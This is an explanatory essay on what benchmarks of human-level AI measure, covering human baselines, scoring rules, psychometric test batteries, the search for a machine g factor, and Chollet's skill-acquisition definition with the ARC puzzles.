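# What benchmarks of human-level general intelligence measure, and whether optimal performance is required

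## What does it mean to call a machine human-level?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad abilities comparable to a person's. Its opposite is narrow AI, such as a chess program or a pocket calculator, which may outdo every person at one task but be useless for anything else. "Human-level AI" means much the same thing as AGI, and MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, has treated the two as equivalent. Neither phrase specifies which abilities count or which person the machine must match. Two people can therefore read the same test results correctly and still disagree about whether a machine is human-level. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, both said that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a test.

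### Where the terms came from

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was using the term "human-level AI" in the 1990s, partly to criticize other researchers. In his 1998 lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, he complained that slow progress had tempted many of them to redefine the field and leave people to do parts of the job that a human-level program should do itself.

The term "artificial general intelligence" appeared a year earlier, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud feared an arms race between states with self-replicating factories and automated armies, and the definition reflects that concern. It covers AI systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason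 with it, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military role, from running a mine to planning a battle. Such systems need not resemble the brain or be conscious. Gubrud also doubted that they would stay at human level for long, because a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would work without tiring, have direct access to databases and fast arithmetic, and be ready to copy without twenty years of education.

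The term spread by another route. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls editing a book on broadly capable AI with Cassio Pennachin around 2002. The working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, so Goertzel asked friends for alternatives, and the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out under that name in 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after choosing the name. The editors had rejected "strong AI", then used for roughly the same thing, because it implied that everyone else's systems were "weak" and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a different claim, about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" also appealed because it recalled the *g* factor, the common ability that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental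 test tend to do well on others.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term "artificial general intelligence" as a reaction by some researchers who thought colleagues working on projects such as Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had lost sight of AI's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, considered the term an insult to those colleagues and points out that game-playing research later helped advance machine intelligence.

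The meaning has since changed. Mitchell notes that when robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, common definitions dropped physical tasks and covered only what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. More recently, the standard has risen. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people. Agüera y Arcas prefers to separate breadth from level of ability. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn to predict text) were general but barely articulate. Goertzel, in the same article, calls the human level "an arbitrary point", since nobody has a reason to think people are the pinnacle of intelligence. Researchers still have to define that level if they want to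 say that a machine has reached it.

### Benchmarks and human baselines

They try to do so with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, describes how researchers pick a phenomenon such as reasoning, turn it into a task, score the task with some metric, and use the score to support a claim about the phenomenon. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for that claim. When it is weak, a high score may be meaningless or misleading.

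A score of 80% is neither high nor low without a comparison, such as the human baseline, which is the result people get on the same benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the machine under the same conditions, including the instructions, worked examples, answer format and permitted tools. Current practice falls well short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text together. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline. The other 52 gave none, so they contain no human figure to support a claim of human-level performance. Only one of the 101 reports stated how much time its human participants had.

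Even a published human baseline describes only a particular group of people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that headlines about AI and human ability contradict each other partly because the results depend heavily on the tasks in the benchmark and the people sampled. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "performs at the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point. Fixing one would still not define general intelligence, because human skill is itself an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks.

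The objection is a good one against the phrase "human-level" on its own, but it is weaker against a claim that specifies the task and the people. "Shorter routes than the median of these 200 adults found" is definite. It is also a much smaller claim than "human-level", and getting from it to "human-level" still takes an argument.

### Five reference points

A machine's result on a task can be compared with at least five levels of performance. Chance is the result expected from random guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options per question. Typical human performance is the median or average result of a stated group. Expert performance is the result achieved by people with training or long practice in the task. The best human performance is the best result among everyone tested. Optimal performance is the best result possible under stated conditions, whether or not anyone has achieved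 it.

A route puzzle shows how much these standards can differ. A driver must visit a set of towns and return home by the shortest possible tour. Psychologists have given people puzzles of this kind, but the numbers here are invented. Suppose the shortest tour is 100 km long. The best person tested finds a tour of 101 km, the median professional route planner 103 km, and the median member of the public 106 km. Visiting the towns in random order takes 300 km. A machine finds a tour of 104 km.

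Whether this machine is "human-level" depends on which people it is compared with, and the term doesn't specify that. The machine meets the standard of a typical member of the public, since its route is 2 km shorter than theirs. It falls just short of the professionals, and its route is 3 km longer than the best person's. The route is also not optimal.

A machine is "superhuman" if it does better than every person tested, which doesn't require optimal performance. A machine that found a tour of 100.5 km would be superhuman even though it hadn't found the shortest tour. Chess programs beat every champion, but nobody has worked out perfect play, so nobody knows how far from it they are. In noughts and crosses, an attentive adult can learn to play perfectly, so no machine can be superhuman.

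"Human-level" is harder to define when the claim covers many tasks at once. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts AGI at roughly the performance of the median individual today. On this account, a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks, and no higher on any of them, would arguably already count as a form of superintelligence, because no human expert is an expert in everything. For full superintelligence, the paper requires a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Human results, like optimal ones, are meaningful only under stated conditions, and the paper specifies a date because the human level changes as people get better tools. In the extreme case, people could meet any standard by first building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer.

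### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

The machine's tour is 104 km long, but its score depends on the scoring method. All-or-nothing scoring gives full marks for the exact answer and zero for anything else. Graded scoring gives credit for coming close, for instance by dividing the shortest possible length by the length found. A third method divides the typical person's length by the length found, so 100% means "as good as the typical person" and a tour shorter than that person's scores above 100%.

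| Who or what found the tour (invented figures) | Length | Exact optimum only | Compared with the optimum | Compared with the median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 300 km | 0% | 33% | 35% |
| Median member of the public | 106 km | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| Machine | 104 km | 0% | 96% | 102% |
| Median professional | 103 km | 0% | 97% | 103% |
| Best person | 101 km | 0% | 99% | 105% |
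| Optimum | 100 km | 100% | 100% | 106% |

So the same tour fails outright, earns about 96%, or beats the human standard, depending on the scoring rule. Under the strictest rule, every human result, including that of the best person alive, gets the same zero as a random tour, so the rule cannot show whether a machine is human-level on this puzzle. Under the graded rule, a random tour already earns 33%. If the scale instead runs from 0% at chance to 100% at the optimum, the machine rises to 98% and the median member of the public to 97%, which makes a real difference between them look negligible.

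Over a whole benchmark, the choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. For example, one solver might always come within 1% of the shortest tour but never find it, while another finds the shortest tour on half the puzzles and returns a random tour on the rest. The first scores 0% and the second 50% under all-or-nothing scoring, but they score about 99% and 67% under graded scoring. Which rule is fairer depends on the consequences of an error. A delivery route that is 4% too long uses roughly 4% more fuel, but a password with one wrong character doesn't work at all.

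Designers of working benchmarks make these choices too. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents unfamiliar interactive puzzles and grades a machine by how many actions it takes compared with people. Ten members of the public try each puzzle. For each level, the designers rank the people who completed it by number of actions and use a player from the middle of that ranking as the human baseline. Because the ranking excludes people who didn't finish, the baseline is a typical successful player, who on a hard level could be noticeably better than the typical person.

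### Four kinds of definition

Definitions of AGI fall into four broad kinds. The first is based on a profile of scores on mental tests. Fortune (2026) reported that a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety divided general intelligence into ten cognitive domains, taken from research on human abilities, and scored AI models on them. The second kind, which includes *ARC-AGI-3*, is based on learning efficiency, or how quickly a system learns unfamiliar tasks. The third is based on paid work. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Scientific American, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The fourth is theoretical and makes no reference to humans. It specifies mathematically how an ideal agent would behave and treats intelligence as closeness to that ideal.

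These kinds of definition use different reference points. The theoretical ideal is optimal by definition. The definition based on paid work seems to compare machines with people who do the job for a living, though it refers only to "humans".

### Matching results and matching methods

A machine can be human-level without working the way people do. A person might solve the route puzzle by sketching a loop around the outer towns and bending it inwards to reach the rest, while a program might compare millions of possible routes. If both find a 104 km route, their results match even though their methods differ.

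The founders' generation of AI researchers usually considered it enough for a machine to match human performance, whatever its methods. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) gives the field's ultimate aim as programs that solve problems and achieve goals "as well as humans", and leaves researchers free to use methods that nobody has observed in people, or far more computing than people can do. McCarthy thought that a machine that passed the Turing test, in which it tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, was intelligent, but that an intelligent machine might fail because it knew too little about people to imitate one. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar choice in 2023 when they proposed levels of AGI based on what a system can do, and left how it does it as a separate scientific question.

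Interpreting a score correctly still requires knowing how the machine achieved it. McCarthy observed that chess programs had reached grandmaster level by using huge amounts of computation in place of understanding, so their results implied little about the other things a human grandmaster can do. Mitchell likewise argues that a machine that matches a person's score on a bar exam or school test can't necessarily do what that person can. McCarthy's simplest example is an intelligence-test task in which children repeat a string of digits. Children who can repeat long strings tend to do well on other mental tasks, but even a very limited computer can repeat them perfectly, so its success is not evidence of the same broader ability.

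## Can intelligence tests designed for people measure a machine?

Repeating digits is one of the dozens of items in an intelligence test. Researchers in psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities with tests, have spent more than a century studying how people's results on such items relate to one another. Two recent proposals for measuring progress towards AGI draw on this research. Both divide general intelligence into ten abilities, though not the same ten, and they set different standards for a machine to meet. Nearly all the evidence that such tests measure intelligence comes from testing people, which is a difficulty for both proposals.

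### How psychologists arrived at general intelligence

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single hidden quantity, *g*, explained why people's scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. Factor analysis is the standard way to look for such quantities. A researcher works out the correlation between every pair of tests, then looks for a small number of underlying factors that would produce those correlations. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, which is the usual statistical measure of how much scores differ. If there are *n* tests and every pair correlates at *r*, the share of the variance that this first component captures is

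(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

For ten unrelated tests, *r* is 0 and the share is 10%, which is what one test contributes by itself. If *r* is 0.5, the share rises to 55%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40–60% as the typical range for tests of people. When psychologists independently built different batteries of tests, the resulting versions of *g* correlated above 0.95. *g* also strongly predicts education, job performance and health.

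The cause of *g* is much less clear. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of the correlations, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain them. Spearman thought this capacity was a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that scores correlate because tests share some of these processes, not because a general capacity exists. Both theories fit the same correlations, and under either one, *g* describes differences between people. If everyone had identical abilities, there would be no *g* to measure, however intelligent they were.

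Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges mental abilities in three layers. The top layer is *g*. The middle layer contains broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and comprehension-knowledge, which they build up through learning. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities such as spatial scanning, which a maze puzzle might test. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones in an influential version of the theory by the psychologist Kevin McGrew. The designers of most major intelligence tests have followed CHC theory, explicitly or implicitly, since around 2000.

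### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns CHC theory into a test for machines. McGrew is one of its 33 authors. The paper defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It scores ten abilities out of 10 each, and a system with all 100 points counts as an AGI.

The list leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from McGrew's version, including touch and smell, because the aim is to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. It also combines two of McGrew's broad abilities into general knowledge, worth 10 points, and splits long-term memory into two abilities worth 20 in total. So what counts as "equal weights" depends partly on how the designers divided the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weights to reward breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

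| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
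| Working memory | Answer questions about a film after watching it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
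| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Most points depend on passing a threshold. To earn the two points for common sense, a system has to exceed 85% on a set of questions about everyday physical situations and 80% on another about everyday morality, with no partial credit and no access to a search engine. Science is worth two points, one for proficiency in physics, chemistry or biology and one for proficiency in another of the three. A system can show proficiency by getting the top grade in the relevant Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. That grade often puts a candidate around the 80th percentile or higher among those who sit the exam. A score of 4 out of 6 on the essay section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, earns all three points for writing. Evaluators should also check, for instance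 by rephrasing the questions, that the system hasn't memorized the answers.

GPT-5's score of 57% means that it earned 57 of the 100 available points, not that it outperforms 57% of adults or is 57% as intelligent as one. The thresholds let a system score 100% despite some wrong answers, and once it has all 10 points for mathematics, further progress in mathematics doesn't raise its score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas, not just someone with a degree. This seems to be a good deal more than the typical graduate can do, since the areas include calculus, economics, history, proofreading and musical judgement. It is still far less than the combined expertise of all well-educated adults, which the definition deliberately doesn't require.

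The definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Evaluators can use the best tests available at the time or judge for themselves whether a system can do the tasks. This protects the definition from developers who train a model on a particular benchmark's questions, but it also means that two careful evaluators could give the same system different scores.

No official scores exist for newer models. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September, AGI Society found that nobody had directly evaluated GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted that month's claims of AGI, on several of the dimensions researchers have proposed. The 57% figure describes a model from 2025, so it isn't a guide to what the best current systems would score.

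### Penalizing a weak ability

GPT-5's 57 points include none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such gaps with what they call "capability contortions". For example, a model that can't learn from yesterday's conversation can reread the transcript. This works for a while, but it takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. They recommend publishing all ten scores because a system could reach 90% overall with no long-term memory storage.

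Adding up points doesn't fit well with the engine comparison, since extra points for mathematics can make up for missing points for memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a generalized mean. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, each from 0 to 100, the formula is

AGIₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The number *p* controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. When *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores matter more. The formula is undefined at 0, so the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores, replaces it there. At −1, the result is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest single score. Fourati averages the results over every *p* from −1 to 1 rather than choosing one value.

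If one machine scores 60 on all ten abilities and another scores 66 on nine and 6 on the tenth, both average 60. The first machine's harmonic mean is also 60, but the second's is 10 / (9/66 + 1/6), which is 33. The weak ability adds about 0.17 to the denominator, while the nine strong ones together add about 0.14.

| Way of combining the scores | Ten scores of 60 | Nine scores of 66 and one of 6 |
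|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 60 | 52 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 60 | 33 |
| Average over *p* from −1 to 1 | 60 | 50 |

The effect is larger on real models. Fourati started from an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 had 58%, and obtained 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

These lower figures depend heavily on how the method treats a zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever the other nine scores were, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1 point out of 100 would give about 39%. Neither choice is obviously right, because a model scores zero on an ability when it passes none of the tests for it, whether it fails them narrowly or completely.

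Fourati also points out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the method, because the 24% and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have given a different match. A better argument is that abilities depend on each other. Reasoning can fail, for example, because working memory is too small. The later section on uneven profiles covers how much a machine's strengths can make up for its weaknesses.

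### Comparing a machine with the whole range of people

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* criticizes earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. A threshold such as 85% may be a sensible guess at what an educated adult can do, but researchers would have to test adults to find out.

The DeepMind framework has ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties. Speed is worth 10 points under the CHC-based definition, but DeepMind recommends measuring it separately on every task rather than counting it as a faculty, because it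 depends partly on hardware and network connections.

The evaluation has three stages. Researchers first test the system on a wide range of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, and others should test the limits of what people can do. In the second stage, researchers give people the same tasks under the same conditions. The proposed sample is a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States. The education requirement is included because many real situations call for knowledge and skills that people develop fully only in adulthood and usually through schooling.

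In the third stage, researchers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles. According to the framework, a system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half the sample on each. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at anything the tests cover. Under the framework, even that system needs further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

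Half of the sample is above the median on any one faculty, but far fewer people are above it on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities correlate, so the true figure is higher. It would be one in eleven if scores followed bell curves and each pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, which is consistent with the share of variance typically attributed to *g*. A machine that is above the median on all ten faculties is therefore better rounded than the typical person, even if it is only slightly above the median on each.

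Percentiles rank a machine only against the people tested, so one that slightly outperforms everyone gets the same result as one that outperforms them by a wide margin. The result doesn't show how close either machine is to optimal performance.

Tools complicate the comparison between people and machines. DeepMind wants to evaluate whole systems, including their built-in tools, because developers increasingly don't reveal how the parts fit together and users never interact with the model alone. But a history test no longer measures what a system remembers if the system can search the web. DeepMind requires at minimum that people get the same tools as the machine. Krakauer would go further. He compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down.

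The framework is still a plan. Its published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and it identifies large gaps in existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Does the test measure the same thing in a machine?

Testing both people and machines shows which of them scores higher, but not that the score means the same thing for both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the problem to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of 0 wouldn't mean it had died. Olawale Salaudeen of MIT co-wrote both this paper and *A Definition of AGI*, so the two camps overlap.

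The technical name for what the critics want is measurement invariance. A test has it if people, or machines, with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Formally,

F(*X* | ability = *y*, group) = F(*X* | ability = *y*)

where *X* stands for the test scores and F for their probability distribution. Psychologists often check this with a simple model of each question or subtest:

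score = α + λ × ability + noise

Here α is the average score of a test-taker with zero ability, and λ, the factor loading, is how much the score rises per unit of ability. Suppose that α is 0 and λ is 2 for people, while α is 50 and λ is 0.5 for machines, perhaps because machines have memorized many of the answers. A score of 60 then corresponds to an ability of 30 in a person but only 20 in a machine. The digit-repeating task is an extreme case, in which λ is 0 for machines.

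Much of the direct evidence comes from personality and attitude tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which factor analysis of language models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire failed to recover the five traits it finds in people. It also covers studies in which rewording a prompt could reverse a model's apparent personality. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes comparing a model's test score with its behaviour in realistic tasks. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), rankings of models by such tests haven't matched rankings by behaviour, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions.

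This evidence is damaging for personality tests, where a model can describe itself as kind without being kind. It doesn't apply directly to ability tests, because a model that correctly answers a new calculus problem has shown that it can solve it. But how much else the model can do is uncertain. People who pass a bar exam have usually learned not to invent court cases, while a model that passes may still invent them. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI, and warn that headlines about AI passing the bar exam encourage this kind of misplaced trust.

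The division into abilities may not apply to machines either. CHC theory separates abilities that are distinct in people. For example, brain damage can take away a person's language but leave the ability to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that large language models show no such clear separation between language and reasoning. If so, separate scores for reading and reasoning could describe a model's results accurately but misrepresent how its abilities are divided.

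Invariance is also hard to test in machines, because testing it requires a sample of them. Psychologists who calibrate a test for English-speaking adults know roughly whom to recruit. Sühr and colleagues ask what the equivalent population would be for language models. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals, and new models appear faster than anyone could calibrate a test on the old ones.

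### Is there a *g* for machines?

Researchers can already test one part of the psychometric case. If *g* comes from correlations between people's scores, they can look for similar correlations between models' scores. Krakauer collected published results on 14 benchmarks for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, code and two levels of mathematics. For these models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores, far above the 40–60% typical of people.

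Scores rise together partly because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. When only models released around the same time were compared, the share was 92% for those from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% for those from April to September 2024. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, it dropped to 64% for models released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first took the same approach, building bigger models with more data, and then began to specialize.

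The samples are too small to establish that decline. The 92% and 77% figures come from seven models each, and the 64% figure from only four. A second common factor would be clearer evidence of specialization, but no second factor passed Krakauer's statistical test, and the test couldn't be run on the last group. The data do support one strong common factor.

Krakauer also reports trade-offs beneath the common factor, where models gain in one area and lose in another, but the negative average correlation isn't evidence of them. After subtracting the common factor from the five sets of scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself would produce a result like this. When five tests contribute almost equally to the common factor, as these did, what remains must add up to roughly zero for each model, so a model that is above expectation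 on one test has to be below it on others. With equal variation left in each test, the average correlation would be exactly −1/4. The particular pairings may still be informative. For example, competition mathematics went with advanced science, and school arithmetic with coding.

The nature of the common factor is as uncertain for machines as for people. Sühr and colleagues suggest that it could simply be the amount of computation used in training, which depends on a model's size and the quantity of its data. A larger study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which Krakauer discusses, covered 591 models and 12 tests and found a common factor that explained about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac interpreted it as achievement, meaning what the models had learned, and found little evidence of the ability to handle new problems. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly objects that skill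 is not intelligence, as the next section discusses.

Even a perfect measurement of this factor wouldn't show how close machines are to AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because their score measures how much one system can do, while a common factor describes how systems differ. A set of weak models could have a very strong common factor if some were slightly better than others at everything. If every company built a machine that scored 100%, the factor would vanish because the scores wouldn't differ. Krakauer concludes from the apparent decline that AI is heading towards a greater variety of specialized abilities rather than towards AGI, but this follows only if "general" is meant in the psychometric sense.

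### What the tests can still support

Defenders of human-based tests can fairly reply that the ten abilities aren't arbitrary, because psychologists worked out the CHC list before anyone argued about language models. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, a company can't quietly narrow the definition after seeing what its model does well. The same paper identifies two gaps in the definition. A system could cover many areas and still fail to cope with new conditions, and the definition doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when a person prompts it.

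*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) agrees that comparisons between groups are uninterpretable without measurement invariance, but notes that a poor fit may come from the method rather than a missing ability. The remedy would then be to keep the concept and redesign the test for machines. Sühr and colleagues also want new tests, but they expect some human concepts to turn out meaningless for machines. They accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking barely did. However, that stability depends on the models having learned from the same data, so it gives little support to comparisons between models and people.

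In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, DeepMind responds with a narrower claim about what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so. A machine can therefore get a score for memory without having a human-like memory. This answers the objection that machines work differently from people, but not the objection that a score on a few tasks may be a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* distinguishes between using a score to describe performance and using it to predict performance. GPT-5's 57% works as a description if the testing was honest and the arithmetic is correct. Before using scores to predict how systems will do on other work, researchers have to check them against results on tasks outside the battery, for systems they didn't use to build the test. Neither use shows that a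 machine has the same internal mechanism as a person, because factor loadings reflect only correlations among scores.

There is little evidence that a machine's test results predict how well it will do real work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives plausible reasons to expect that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, and that one with poor social understanding will struggle with complicated human interactions. But it acknowledges that researchers have yet to demonstrate these links, and it advises anyone deploying a system to test it on the actual work.

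## Is intelligence the ability to learn quickly?

A system can score highly on most tests by knowing a great deal, even if it learned slowly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that such scores can't measure intelligence. Developers can give a system any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task or training the system on unlimited data. Skill obtained this way isn't evidence that the system could handle a task its developers hadn't planned for.

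Skill at a single task can't prove that a machine is intelligent, unless the task is to learn a wide range of new tasks. McCarthy's example is chess. A person who plays well must have learned to, using a general ability that could have been used to learn something else. A program may play well because it follows rules that programmers wrote, or because it practiced on more games than a person could play in a lifetime. Chollet attributes the intelligence behind such a program to the researchers who made it.

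Chollet concluded that intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on new tasks relative to the knowledge and experience it is given. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at a set of unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

### Chollet's formula

The formula expresses knowledge, experience and difficulty in one unit, the length of computer programs. For any program *S*, H(*S*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *S*. H(*S* | *X*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *S* when it can also use *X*. If *X* already contains most of *S*, H(*S* | *X*) is small.

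For a given task, let *S* be the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill, θ, in the final test. Let *R* be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and *M* the system before training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when *R* and *M* are both available:

GD = H(*S* | *R*, *M*) / H(*S*)

If the test closely resembles the training, *R* already solves it and GD is near 0. If the test is full of surprises, GD is higher. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts:

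P = (H(*S*) − H(*S* | *M*)) / H(*S*)

Experience is the share that the training data supply. At each step *t*, the system *Mₜ* receives some data *Dₜ*, and the formula adds up how much each batch of data shortens the remaining work:

E = Σₜ (H(*S* | *Mₜ*) − H(*S* | *Mₜ*, *Dₜ*)) / H(*S*)

Data that have nothing to do with the solution don't shorten it, so they don't count as experience. The intelligence of the system over a range of tasks is then

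I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(*C*) × GD / (P + E)]

Here ω is the weight the tester gives the task, and *C* is a curriculum, a possible course of training that brings the system to skill θ. The sum is over these curricula, each with probability p(*C*). Without the weights and probabilities, the formula amounts to skill times generalization difficulty, divided by priors plus experience.

Suppose that three systems reach the same skill at the same game, each through a single course of training. The numbers are invented.

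| System | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Generalization difficulty (GD) | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Program with the solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast learner scores six times as high as the slow one because it reached the same skill from less information and had to generalize further from its training. The program with the solution built in scores zero, however well it plays, because it had nothing left to work out.

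No general procedure can find the shortest program for every *S*, so nobody can calculate a real system's intelligence this way. Chollet offered the formula as a guide for designing tests and said other definitions could be valid too. The formula leaves out computation, time and energy, which Chollet treated separately.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems built for Chollet's puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency, and cites this gap as support for the definition. The gap supports measuring some kind of efficiency, but a system that is cheap to run may have learned from as many examples as an expensive one.

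Other researchers accept the measure but not the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether intelligence can be reduced to it. Under CHC theory, for instance, learned knowledge is also part of intelligence. A gifted first-year medical student may learn faster than a doctor with thirty years' experience, but most patients would choose the doctor. Chollet could reply that the patients want skill, which he agrees is the right thing to measure when performing the specified task is the only goal.

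### Puzzles that need little knowledge

Chollet wanted a test that relies only on knowledge people are born with, so that studying would help neither people nor machines. He took his list of this knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. According to this theory, people innately expect objects to hold together and persist, expect some objects to pursue goals, can compare and add small numbers, and understand basic geometry. The resulting puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, contain no words or learned symbols such as arrows.

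Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells per grid and up to ten colours. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to keep the largest shape and erase the rest. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format, but its puzzles combine several rules or steps. People work for an average of about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first set and about five minutes on one from the second.

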